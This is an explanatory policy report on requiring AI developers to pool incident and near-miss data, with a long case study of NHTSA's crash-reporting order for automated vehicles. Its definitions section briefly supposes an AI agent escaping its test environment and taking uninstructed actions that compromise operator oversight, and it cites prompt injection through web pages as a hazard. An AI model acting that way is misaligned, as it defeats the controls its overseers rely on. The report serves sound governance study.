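# Required Sharing of AI Incident Data Among Competing Developers

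## What pooling incident data means and why it might have to be required

Companies that build AI systems learn a lot from their systems' failures, but they keep much of what they learn to themselves. Required sharing of incident data would legally oblige competing developers to pool their records of failures and near misses, so that when one company finds a fault, the others can check for it too. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare have long had reporting systems that serve some of the same purposes. The idea is newer and mostly untried for general-purpose AI, which includes systems with many uses, such as large language models.

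Required pooling could make AI systems safer, most obviously by helping developers learn from one another's failures. A developer that hears of a rival's failure can look for the same weakness in its own system and repair it. Reporting rules can also deter failures, because a company that must report them has a reason to prevent them, and improve oversight, because officials who know what is going wrong can step in or write better rules.

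*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries. It cites a study by Kesari of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Kesari found that the laws cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practice. Mandatory reporting could have produced this gain without any company learning from a competitor.

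### Regulators, the public and rivals

A developer can report a failure to regulators, the public or rival developers. People call all three "sharing", which causes confusion because a law can handle one well without addressing the others.

Information usually flows one way when a developer notifies a regulator of an incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines reporting as formally notifying a government body after an event that meets set criteria, generally because the law requires it, while information sharing is ongoing, goes in several directions and aims at prevention.

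Competitors can read a company's public incident report, but so can customers, journalists and opposing lawyers, and the company writes with them in mind. A careful legal department is likely to take out the details that a competitor's engineers would most want, such as the logs and the exact chain of events.

Pooling means combining incident data from several developers so that each can learn from the others' failures. A law therefore counts as requiring pooling only if the lessons must reach competing developers. Developers may share them directly, or through a regulator or neutral third party that first removes anything that would reveal whose system failed (de-identification).

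Most official work on AI incidents in 2026 has not addressed sharing among competing developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. The last three headings cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly, but no heading covers competitors. In the same month, the White House's AI task force put an official in charge of designing a process for labs to flag incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a process in which the flags go to federal officials. The European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September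 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### Incidents and near misses

An incident, broadly, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. These are working definitions, and sources draw the boundary differently. Wei and Heim, for instance, count near misses as a kind of incident, alongside what they call harm events.

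*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm" events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only harm that happened, as does the EU's AI Act for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA base their definition on control rather than harm. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent (a system that acts by itself toward a goal) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not those actions affect anyone outside the company.

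Suppose an agent escapes its test environment, and engineers stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers. Under the federal guidance, this is a control incident. Wei and Heim would call it a near miss, and it does not meet the OECD definition of an incident. Developers who follow different definitions could therefore pool their counts and get a total that does not measure any one kind of event.

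Whether the pool includes near misses matters because they can far outnumber the events that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Nobody knows whether AI has similar proportions. If it does, a pool of harm events alone would leave out most of the available lessons. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

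### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim break the design of any incident reporting system into seven dimensions. The table gives their options, and the last column applies each one to pooling among rivals.

| Dimension | Options | What pooling among rivals calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Actors who submit and receive reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Developers at both ends, perhaps with an intermediary |
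| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety above all, since details of security holes can help attackers |
| Level of harm | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events | Near misses as well as harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | The point in dispute |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Names hidden from rivals, if not from the intermediary |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with other developers, then repairs |

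On the level of harm, a hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself, and a situation arises when that condition is exposed to the outside world. A model that will follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page has a hazard. Giving it a browser creates a situation, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

The dimensions constrain one another, and the policy goal constrains the others most. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. Most existing systems fall into two groups. Mandatory systems tend to cover severe harm and send reports to a government agency, and they sometimes lead to penalties. Systems for near misses tend to be voluntary, and safety researchers agree that they should not punish people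 for reporting their own near misses.

Required pooling draws on both families, taking its enforcement from the accountability side and nearly everything else from the learning side. The combination is unusual, and much of the argument is about whether it can work.

### Why developers share too little

The argument for a mandate rests on an imbalance described in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The organisation that shares an incident bears the drawbacks, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) called this "a classic collective action problem", made worse when a developer cannot trust competitors to share in return. It also noted that incident sharing could become a requirement.

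A small example with invented numbers shows why developers might not share voluntarily even when all would benefit. Four developers each have one lesson worth sharing. Sharing it sets a developer back 10 points, in embarrassment and lost advantage, and benefits each of the other three by 5. If all four share, each loses 10, gains 15 and ends up 5 ahead. But a developer that stays silent while the other three share gains 15 and loses nothing, and one that shares while the others stay silent loses 10. Whatever the others do, a developer is 10 points better off staying silent. So all four stay silent, and each misses the 5 points it would have gained if all had shared. A mandate, if it works, removes the option of staying silent.

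A mandate benefits developers only if the loss from sharing is small enough. If that loss rises from 10 to 20 in the example, a mandate leaves every developer 5 worse off. It might still be worth having, because the calculation leaves out the people whom AI failures harm, but developers would then have strong reason to resist it. Anything that reduces the loss from sharing, including de-identification, makes a mandate easier to justify but also less necessary.

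Economists studied the same problem in computer security well before large language models. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed firms that weigh better security against the temptation to take information without giving any. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* calls this free riding, and adds that a company may hide an attack for fear that the news would hurt its sales or share price.

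Developers can also be encouraged to share incident data without a mandate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. It also suggests a kind of bond that developers pay up front and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. In the example above, a strict reciprocity rule would be enough without a law, since a developer that shared nothing would lose the 15. Reciprocity works less well when some developers need the pool much less than others do.

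### The case for leaving it voluntary

A law can require companies to report incidents, but candour is much harder to ensure. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as "heavily trust-dependent" and warns that its value erodes quickly once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. The Forum would limit mandatory reporting to events above a clear threshold and leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. It represents companies that a wider mandate would burden, so its preference is unsurprising, but the worry about candour also has independent support.

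Some of that support comes from aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to its being run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA de-identifies the reports, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use them to punish anyone.

Mandates can also backfire. Kolt and colleagues point out that having to disclose safety test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. Wei and Heim note that firms may keep fewer incident records if they expect those records to appear in court, and that vague rules encourage evasion. When US road-safety officials left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later voluntarily recalled vehicles for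 the same defects the officials had identified.

But voluntary systems have also failed. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model, again with NASA as host, but only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A trusted host and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than like railroads, given how hard they compete and how reluctant they have been to share technical details of their models. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described similar problems in healthcare, where voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

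Several proposals combine mandatory reporting with voluntary channels or legal protection. CSET favours mandatory reporting of some incidents and voluntary reporting of the rest. GovAI would go further and make near-miss reporting mandatory, while piloting safe harbors, which are legal rules that shield a company from specified liability for what it reports. That pairing answers the objection about candour more directly than a mandate alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants also thought safe harbors could help, and that without such protection companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. However, a safe harbor cannot make a company look for failures it would rather not find.

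### What a pool adds when failures are rare

Pooling has its clearest statistical advantage with rare failures. Take a fault that shows up once in every 100,000 runs of a system, and four developers who each make 50,000 runs. A run might be an agent working for some hours on a long task. (In ordinary chat a large developer passes 50,000 exchanges very quickly, and would need a pool only for much rarer faults.)

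Each developer should expect 0.5 failures, and the four together should expect 2. When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing any particular number of them. If the expected number is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), and the chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2).

| | Runs | Expected failures (λ) | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
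|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Pool of four | 200,000 | 2 | 86% | 32% |

The last column may matter more than the one before it, because engineers can easily dismiss a single strange event as a fluke. With three, they can start to ask what the events have in common, but a developer working alone almost never sees three.

A pool lets all four developers learn of a fault that any one of them has seen. The chance that at least one of them sees it is 86% with or without the pool. Without the pool, though, there is a 47% chance (86 minus 39) that a given developer has seen nothing while at least one rival already has. The pool also saves time, because a developer working alone would need four times as many runs to reach the same 86%, and the fault would remain in place during those runs.

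All of this assumes that the four systems share the flaw and fail at the same rate. If only one of them has it, the pool has the same 39% chance of containing a case as that developer has alone. The pooled failure rate is also misleading, because it divides one system's failures by all four developers' runs, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 looks like 1 in 400,000. The other three developers may spend time looking for a fault they do not have. If two of the four systems share the flaw, the pool has a 63% chance of containing at least one case and an 8% chance of containing three or more.

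How often rival systems share flaws is an empirical question. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts how an incident in an OpenAI security test in the summer of 2026 led to the discovery of similar, undisclosed incidents at other firms. This suggests that rival systems sometimes share flaws, but similar incidents are weaker evidence than a common cause would be, and they don't show that incidents occur at equal rates across firms.

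The calculation also assumes that developers notice and report every failure. Suppose all four systems have the flaw but only half the failures reach the pool. The expected number drops from 2 to 1, and the chances are again 63% and 8%, just as if two of the four members had left the pool.

The benefit of pooling also depends on a developer's size. If one developer makes 150,000 of the 200,000 runs and the other three split the rest equally, the large developer has a 78% chance of seeing the fault on its own, and pooling raises that only to 86%. Each small developer's chance rises from 15% to 86%. The large developer contributes the most data but gains the least, so a reciprocity rule gives it little reason to join. The case for requiring companies to share is strongest for a company in that position.

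### Four tests for a reporting system

To find out whether required pooling works, one has to look at existing systems, because the incentive argument and the arithmetic don't settle it. The same four tests apply to each system: whether its reports are complete, whether it has exposure data, who receives the lesson, and whether there is evidence of a resulting fix.

Completeness is the share of reportable events that are in the data. Researchers can sometimes estimate it. In the longer version of their paper, posted in 2025, Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported, with at least ten other systems supplementing the main one. AI developers are in a worse position because some failures never trigger an alarm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors,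 reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Exposure data measures how much a system was used, such as miles driven or runs made. Without it, ten failures in a thousand runs would look the same as ten in a million. This applies to AI agents as well as to the automated vehicles whose crashes US companies have had to report since 2021. Exposure data is also needed to interpret a record with no failures. A developer with no failures in 50,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 6 in 100,000. With no failures in 200,000 pooled runs, that limit would fall to about 1.5 in 100,000, provided the systems are alike.

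A developer may report an incident fully to a regulator without other developers learning anything from it. Kolt and colleagues would give governments the most detailed information, including how developers train their models, and give other developers only what concerns risks, harms and remedies. An incident report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data. This would protect trade secrets, but it might also remove details that engineers need to find the same fault in other systems.

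Evidence that shared reports led to a fix is the hardest to find. Sidhu and colleagues write that collecting incident reports does not by itself reduce risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies a gap between reporting and mitigation. GovAI proposes that regulators require a plan to fix each failure, check that the developer carried it out, and make sure the lesson reaches the rest of the industry. The strongest evidence for pooling would be a change at one company traceable to a failure at another.

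## The US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles and what it produced

The United States has required companies to report incidents involving one kind of AI since 2021. That year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that polices vehicle defects, ordered car and technology companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. NHTSA publishes much of what it receives, so the companies can read about one another's crashes, but they are not required to.

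The rule, Standing General Order 2021-01 (the Order), covers two types of system. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving under set conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep supervising. Level 2 systems are in millions of cars, most of them privately owned.

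### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued the Order under federal vehicle safety law, which lets the agency "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports" (49 U.S.C. § 30166). Automation software counts as vehicle equipment under the same law, so its makers must recall it if it has a safety defect. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting requirement, calls the Order an early-warning mechanism for finding such defects. NHTSA designed it to identify individual crashes that deserve a closer look, not to measure how safe each system is.

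Carmakers already had to send NHTSA some reports of deaths and injuries before 2021. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which makes the case for renewal to White House budget officials, explains that those reports were inadequate because they arrived only quarterly, covered only cases in which someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify vehicles with automation.

The Order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include makers of vehicles and automation equipment, as well as operators of ADS vehicles. A named company must report a serious enough crash on a US public road if its system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. The 30 seconds allow for the handover between the system and the driver, and for confusion about which of them is in control. If only the moment of impact counted, a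 company would not have to report a crash in which the driver took over a second earlier.

The threshold for seriousness is lower for an ADS, because no human is supposed to be driving.

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
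| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |
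| No physical impact | No report | No report |

As the last row shows, the order excludes near misses. If a robotaxi runs a red light and misses a cyclist by a few centimetres, the company doesn't have to report it, even if the company or its competitors could learn from the event. Some commenters on the renewal wanted the order to cover more than crashes, but NHTSA declined to add near misses, or cases in which the automation successfully stepped in, because they would increase the reporting burden.

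The deadline runs from the day a company has "notice" of a crash. Under the Order's broad definition, a news story, customer complaint, lawsuit or signal from the car is enough, even if the company has not verified it. NHTSA prefers to receive an unconfirmed report while the evidence is fresh. However, companies do not have to look for crashes, and those that collect little data from their cars may never hear of some.

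The company then fills in an online form, identifying the vehicle and describing the road, the crash scene and what the vehicle hit. It also states whether the system was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was built for) and recounts the crash in free text. If the company later learns something materially new about any of nine listed items, such as the severity of an injury, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month.

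Companies that fail to report face civil penalties. The original 2021 order put these at up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA has used this power at least once. In 2024, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.

### What NHTSA makes public

NHTSA posts the reports on its website as spreadsheets, which it updates monthly. Each row gives the reporting company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash and most of the other answers on the form. NHTSA removes personal information, including the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, but does not check the rest. According to the agency's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files reproduce what the companies submitted,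 apart from redactions and five fields that NHTSA generates.

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three answers confidential as business information: the version of the automation feature, whether the system was within its design domain, and the narrative. These can be the most informative parts of a report. Without them, a reader may know that a particular model hit a parked car in a given month with its automation engaged, but not which software was running, whether it was supposed to work on that road, or what happened just before the crash.

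Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, objected to these redactions in comments to NHTSA. It accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argued that companies should rarely if ever be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road. The redactions were still at issue in November, when Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on three fatal US crashes from NHTSA filings and asked how much the public can learn from redacted records.

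NHTSA says it will review the confidentiality claims to see whether it can release more. It also says federal law forbids it to share protected information with third parties, including state governments. Competing developers therefore have no more access than the public does.

### What the 2025 amendment relaxed

NHTSA has amended the Order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The broad definitions of a crash and of notice have stayed much the same. The third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, made the biggest cuts to what companies must report.

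| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a death, hospital treatment or a crash involving a vulnerable road user | 1 day, then an update within 10 days | 5 days, then updates only if there is news |
| Vulnerable road users | Any crash that involved one | Crashes in which a vehicle struck one |
| Minor ADS crashes | All of them | Those above the thresholds in the previous table |
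| Level 2 crashes in which a tow was the only trigger | Report | No report |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has different information |
| A month with nothing to report | A report confirming that | No report |
| The form | More fields | Fewer fields |

NHTSA gave practical reasons for these changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not begin its own follow-up for several days. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion, because officials could not always tell at first that two reports described the same crash. After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA also believed that minor collisions were less likely to give it anything to act on.

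Those reasons make sense for an agency looking for defects, but some of the cuts hurt other readers of the reports more than they hurt NHTSA. Under the old rules, a company with no crashes had to say so every month. Now a month without a report could mean that nothing happened, that the company heard of nothing, or that it failed to report. A minor bump that doesn't justify a federal investigation might still interest an engineer at another company whose vehicles make the same mistake.

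### The renewal of 2026

The Order is not a permanent regulation. US agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from the public, and nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid approval number. OMB first approved the Order's reports for six months, after an emergency review that NHTSA requested in 2021. It approved them for three more years in March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA announced that it was asking for another three.

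NHTSA also plans to write the Order into its regulations so that it no longer needs renewing, but the plan has slipped. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's alert from 2025, expected a proposal that November, before the Order was due to expire in April 2026. In its notice of May 2026, NHTSA was still only planning the rule. In June 2026, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme that could have provided a second source of data. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that participants would have accepted reporting and public disclosure duties in return for possible exemptions from vehicle safety standards.

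NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports backed it and cited its own survey of 2,228 US adults, in which 89% said self-driving car companies should have to report collisions and other safety incidents to regulators. Apart from the redactions, its main criticism was of the notice rule. Consumer Reports wanted any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles to have a duty to find and report incidents.

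The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, said that it did not oppose data collection in general but objected to continuing the Order in its current form. Level 2 features are spreading fast, and by the Alliance's figures, one common combination of steering and speed control was available in roughly half of new vehicles of model year 2025. The Alliance argued that a reporting duty on that scale should come from a formal rulemaking with public comment. It asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports entirely, shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to the 5 seconds used in a UN regulation, and count the five-day deadline in business days.

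Dropping Level 2 would have removed a large part of the data. The Alliance argued that NHTSA would still learn of problems from owners' complaints and the older early-warning reports, but NHTSA had created the Order because those reports were too slow and did not identify automated vehicles. A 5-second window would also have excluded crashes in which the driver took control 10 or 20 seconds before impact, though it's less clear how many of those crashes reveal anything about the automation.

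NHTSA rejected all three requests and kept the Order as it was. It also rejected proposed additions, including mileage data and independent verification of reports. It said that adding mileage would change the focus of a programme not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The Order therefore collects no exposure data, and the Alliance cited this lack as a reason to doubt the usefulness of the crash counts.

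### How many reports, and at what cost

NHTSA published its first totals in June 2022, after roughly ten months of reporting. Companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems engaged, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. Six people died in the Level 2 crashes. Companies also reported 130 crashes of ADS vehicles, including 62 from Waymo.

The numbers are now much larger. For the renewal, NHTSA estimated how many reports it would receive in an average year under the current rules:

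| Type of report | Companies reporting | Reports a year | Company hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, first report within 5 days | 43 | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, updates | 43 | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, first report within 5 days | 67 | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, updates | 67 | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly reports of lesser crashes | 67 | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| Total, with 2 hours for new accounts | | 9,574 | 19,208 |

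These figures are estimates, but NHTSA says the Level 2 figure matches what it has received since the rules changed. The ADS figures are projections from reports filed under earlier versions of the Order. By those projections, just over half of reportable ADS crashes (2,810 of 5,425) would be serious enough for the five-day deadline. Air bag deployment is the most common trigger among all reports under the revised Order, according to the Alliance.

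The growth in reports since 2022 is weak evidence of whether the systems have become more dangerous, because many more cars now have them and NHTSA has no mileage data to compare with the crashes. The two types of system are also hard to compare with each other. NHTSA expects more first reports about ADS vehicles than about Level 2 cars, even though far fewer ADS vehicles are on the road, partly because an ADS company must report minor collisions that a Level 2 manufacturer does not have to report.

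The cost of reporting is modest: NHTSA estimates about $2.4 million a year for the whole industry, or about $22,000 for the average company. The agency assumes that each report takes two hours, shared among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer, and costs about $253. The estimated hours have fallen by more than a third from 31,319 a year under the previous version of the Order, because of the 2025 cuts and the companies' growing experience.

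The Alliance says these figures leave out most of the work, because a manufacturer must review every crash it hears of to find the few it has to report. To show the volume, it cites the roughly 18,000 claims and notices a year that went to NHTSA under the older rules between 2018 and 2022. The objection is fair, but the sums are still small. Screening each of those for 15 minutes would add 4,500 hours, or about 23%, to NHTSA's total. Even if NHTSA's estimate were ten times too low, the average company would pay about $220,000 a year. Large manufacturers would pay much more than the average, though they also sell most of the cars.

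NHTSA expects its analysts to spend about 6,600 hours a year on a first reading of the reports, which is the work of three or four full-time people and costs around $708,000. They need about 15 minutes for three-quarters of the reports and an average of two hours for the rest, and then decide which crashes to investigate further. These figures give no reason to think that money would be the main obstacle to a similar system for other kinds of AI. A language model developer might find it much harder to recognise an incident, because it has no signal as clear as an air bag deploying.

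### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA says Level 2 reports under the Order have "informed numerous NHTSA investigations". Its notice doesn't list the investigations, and "informed" could mean anything from starting an investigation to adding a few cases to one already under way. The reports' role has varied from one investigation to another.

The Order's clearest success concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a defect investigation after identifying four reports under the Order of crashes in poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The Order worked as NHTSA designed it to, since a few similar reports revealed a pattern that one report alone might not have shown. But all four reports came from Tesla, so finding the pattern did not depend on combining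 data from competitors.

NHTSA opened its earlier and larger investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, only weeks after issuing the Order, because of 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Nearly all of those crashes happened before the Order existed, and officials found the problem without reports filed under it. Later reports may well have strengthened the case, and the investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023.

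Consumer Reports cites findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, about two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The federal government therefore knew of the Philadelphia crash before Ford could report it, though Ford's report under the Order may still have added detail.

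The Order also doesn't require companies to report serious driving failures unless they contribute to a collision. In 2026, Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways and recalled thousands of them because some had driven fast through road works, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A regulator relying only on the crash reports would not have learned of either problem until a car hit something.

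The Order therefore cannot be credited with every investigation into the kinds of crash it covers. In September 2026, for example, NHTSA began investigating comma.ai, which makes a driver assistance system called openpilot. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the crashes involved stopped vehicles and also injured 11 people. Crashes that severe tend to attract police, reporters and lawyers, any of whom might alert NHTSA.

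NHTSA's explanation for relaxing the one-day deadline supports this caution. The agency said most companies contact it directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the form. The Order probably adds the most information about crashes that are serious but not newsworthy, such as one on a foggy highway in which an air bag deploys but nobody is badly hurt. Without a duty to report, people outside the company might not notice that several such crashes were related.

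### What competitors can learn from the reports

Engineers at rival companies can download NHTSA's files every month, and some reports are useful even with few details. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four new ADS crash reports from Tesla, one of them classified as a remote operator collision. Any robotaxi company whose staff can control its cars remotely would have reason to check its own procedures.

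How much more the engineer could learn depends on what Tesla, or any other company, chose to withhold. Kolt and colleagues proposed that AI developers tell one another about hazards and remedies while keeping the design of their models secret. The Order allows something close to the reverse, since a company can ask NHTSA to withhold its account of how the crash happened. The reports also do not have to describe a repair. Companies report recalls and software fixes under separate rules. NHTSA publishes that information too, but a competitor would have to match each fix to the crashes that prompted it.

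The Order accounts for companies reading one another's reports, but only to prevent duplicates. A company that learns of a crash solely from another company's report does not have to file its own unless it has something to add. It has no duty to ask whether its own system could fail in the same way, to test for the fault, or to tell NHTSA what it finds.

No company is publicly known to have changed its system because of a rival's report under the Order. This is weak evidence that none has, because an engineer who found a useful case in the spreadsheet could fix the problem quietly, and the company would have little reason to announce that its system had the same flaw as a competitor's. Still, a known example would be the strongest kind of evidence for pooling, and none has emerged after five years of compulsory reporting and thousands of published reports, even though this is the case where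 one might most expect to find it.

The closest example of an industry-wide lesson came from NHTSA. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, told self-driving car companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). He planned to meet the developers about it within weeks. Companies whose cars had not yet obstructed emergency vehicles therefore heard about the problem from a regulator with a view of the whole industry. NHTSA probably did not learn of the pattern mainly from crash reports, because a robotaxi can obstruct an ambulance without hitting anything.

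Morrison also wants to turn such lessons into requirements. NHTSA is working on tests of "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, which it hopes to finalize before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If it succeeds, one company's failure could lead to a test that every manufacturer has to pass, including those that never read the crash reports.

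## Missing, late and incomparable reports in the crash data

NHTSA publishes most of what companies report without checking it, so the public files contain the same gaps and errors. The files leave out crashes that no company heard about, and some reports arrived months late or omitted the most important information. Even accurate reports are hard to compare, because some companies detect far more of their crashes than others, and none has to report how many miles its vehicles drove.

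### Crashes that never reach the files

A company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. This is a small problem for robotaxis, whose operators normally monitor every vehicle. But many Level 2 cars send the manufacturer little data, and NHTSA warns that the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on, and the manufacturer may not realise that it has to report the crash.

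A wireless link to the manufacturer is not enough to ensure that it learns of crashes promptly. Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise in early 2024 only weeks after they happened, although both cars were sending it data (telematics). Ford had designed the data collection to evaluate BlueCruise, not to detect crashes, and it did not cover air bag deployment. The NTSB found that the car in Philadelphia had started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact, but the call data did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

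Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. At least 16 began with the driver or the driver's representative. The records list telematics as the source of only two, and neither is a clear case of a customer's car alerting Ford by itself. One involved a system Ford was testing, and according to its description, the driver reported the other.

Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85% of all Level 2 reports. No other carmaker filed more than 99, and nine filed fewer than 10. Telematics was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports but, judging by the NTSB's percentages, only about a quarter of other companies' reports.

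Heavy use probably explains part of Tesla's lead in crash reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation for the electric-car news site Electrek, believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's. But other companies' systems are common too. The NTSB cites a study of nine other large carmakers, which found that 54% of their model year 2023 vehicles could keep themselves centred in a lane. The NTSB thought the gap in reports was too large for differences between the systems to explain, and concluded that the files probably miss many Level 2 crashes. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many are missing.

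The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. This goes further than the duty Consumer Reports proposed, which a carmaker could avoid by leaving out the monitoring equipment.

### Why better detection can look like worse safety

Suppose two carmakers, A and B, have equally safe Level 2 systems. Each company's customers drive 1 billion miles with the system on and have 100 crashes serious enough to report. A's cars send crash alerts, so A learns of 90% of its crashes. B relies mostly on customers to tell it about crashes and learns of 30%.

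| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| True number of crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the company detects and reports | 90 | 30 |
| Apparent crashes per 100 million miles | 9 | 3 |
| Crashes in insurers' records | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, crashes also in NHTSA's files | 45 | 15 |
| Estimated share that the company detects | 90% | 30% |
| Corrected number of crashes | 100 | 100 |

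Company A's vehicles appear to crash three times as often as Company B's, although the true rates are the same. Adjusting for mileage would not correct the error, because both companies' customers drove the same distance. If B installed A's equipment, its reported crashes would triple even if the actual number of crashes stayed the same.

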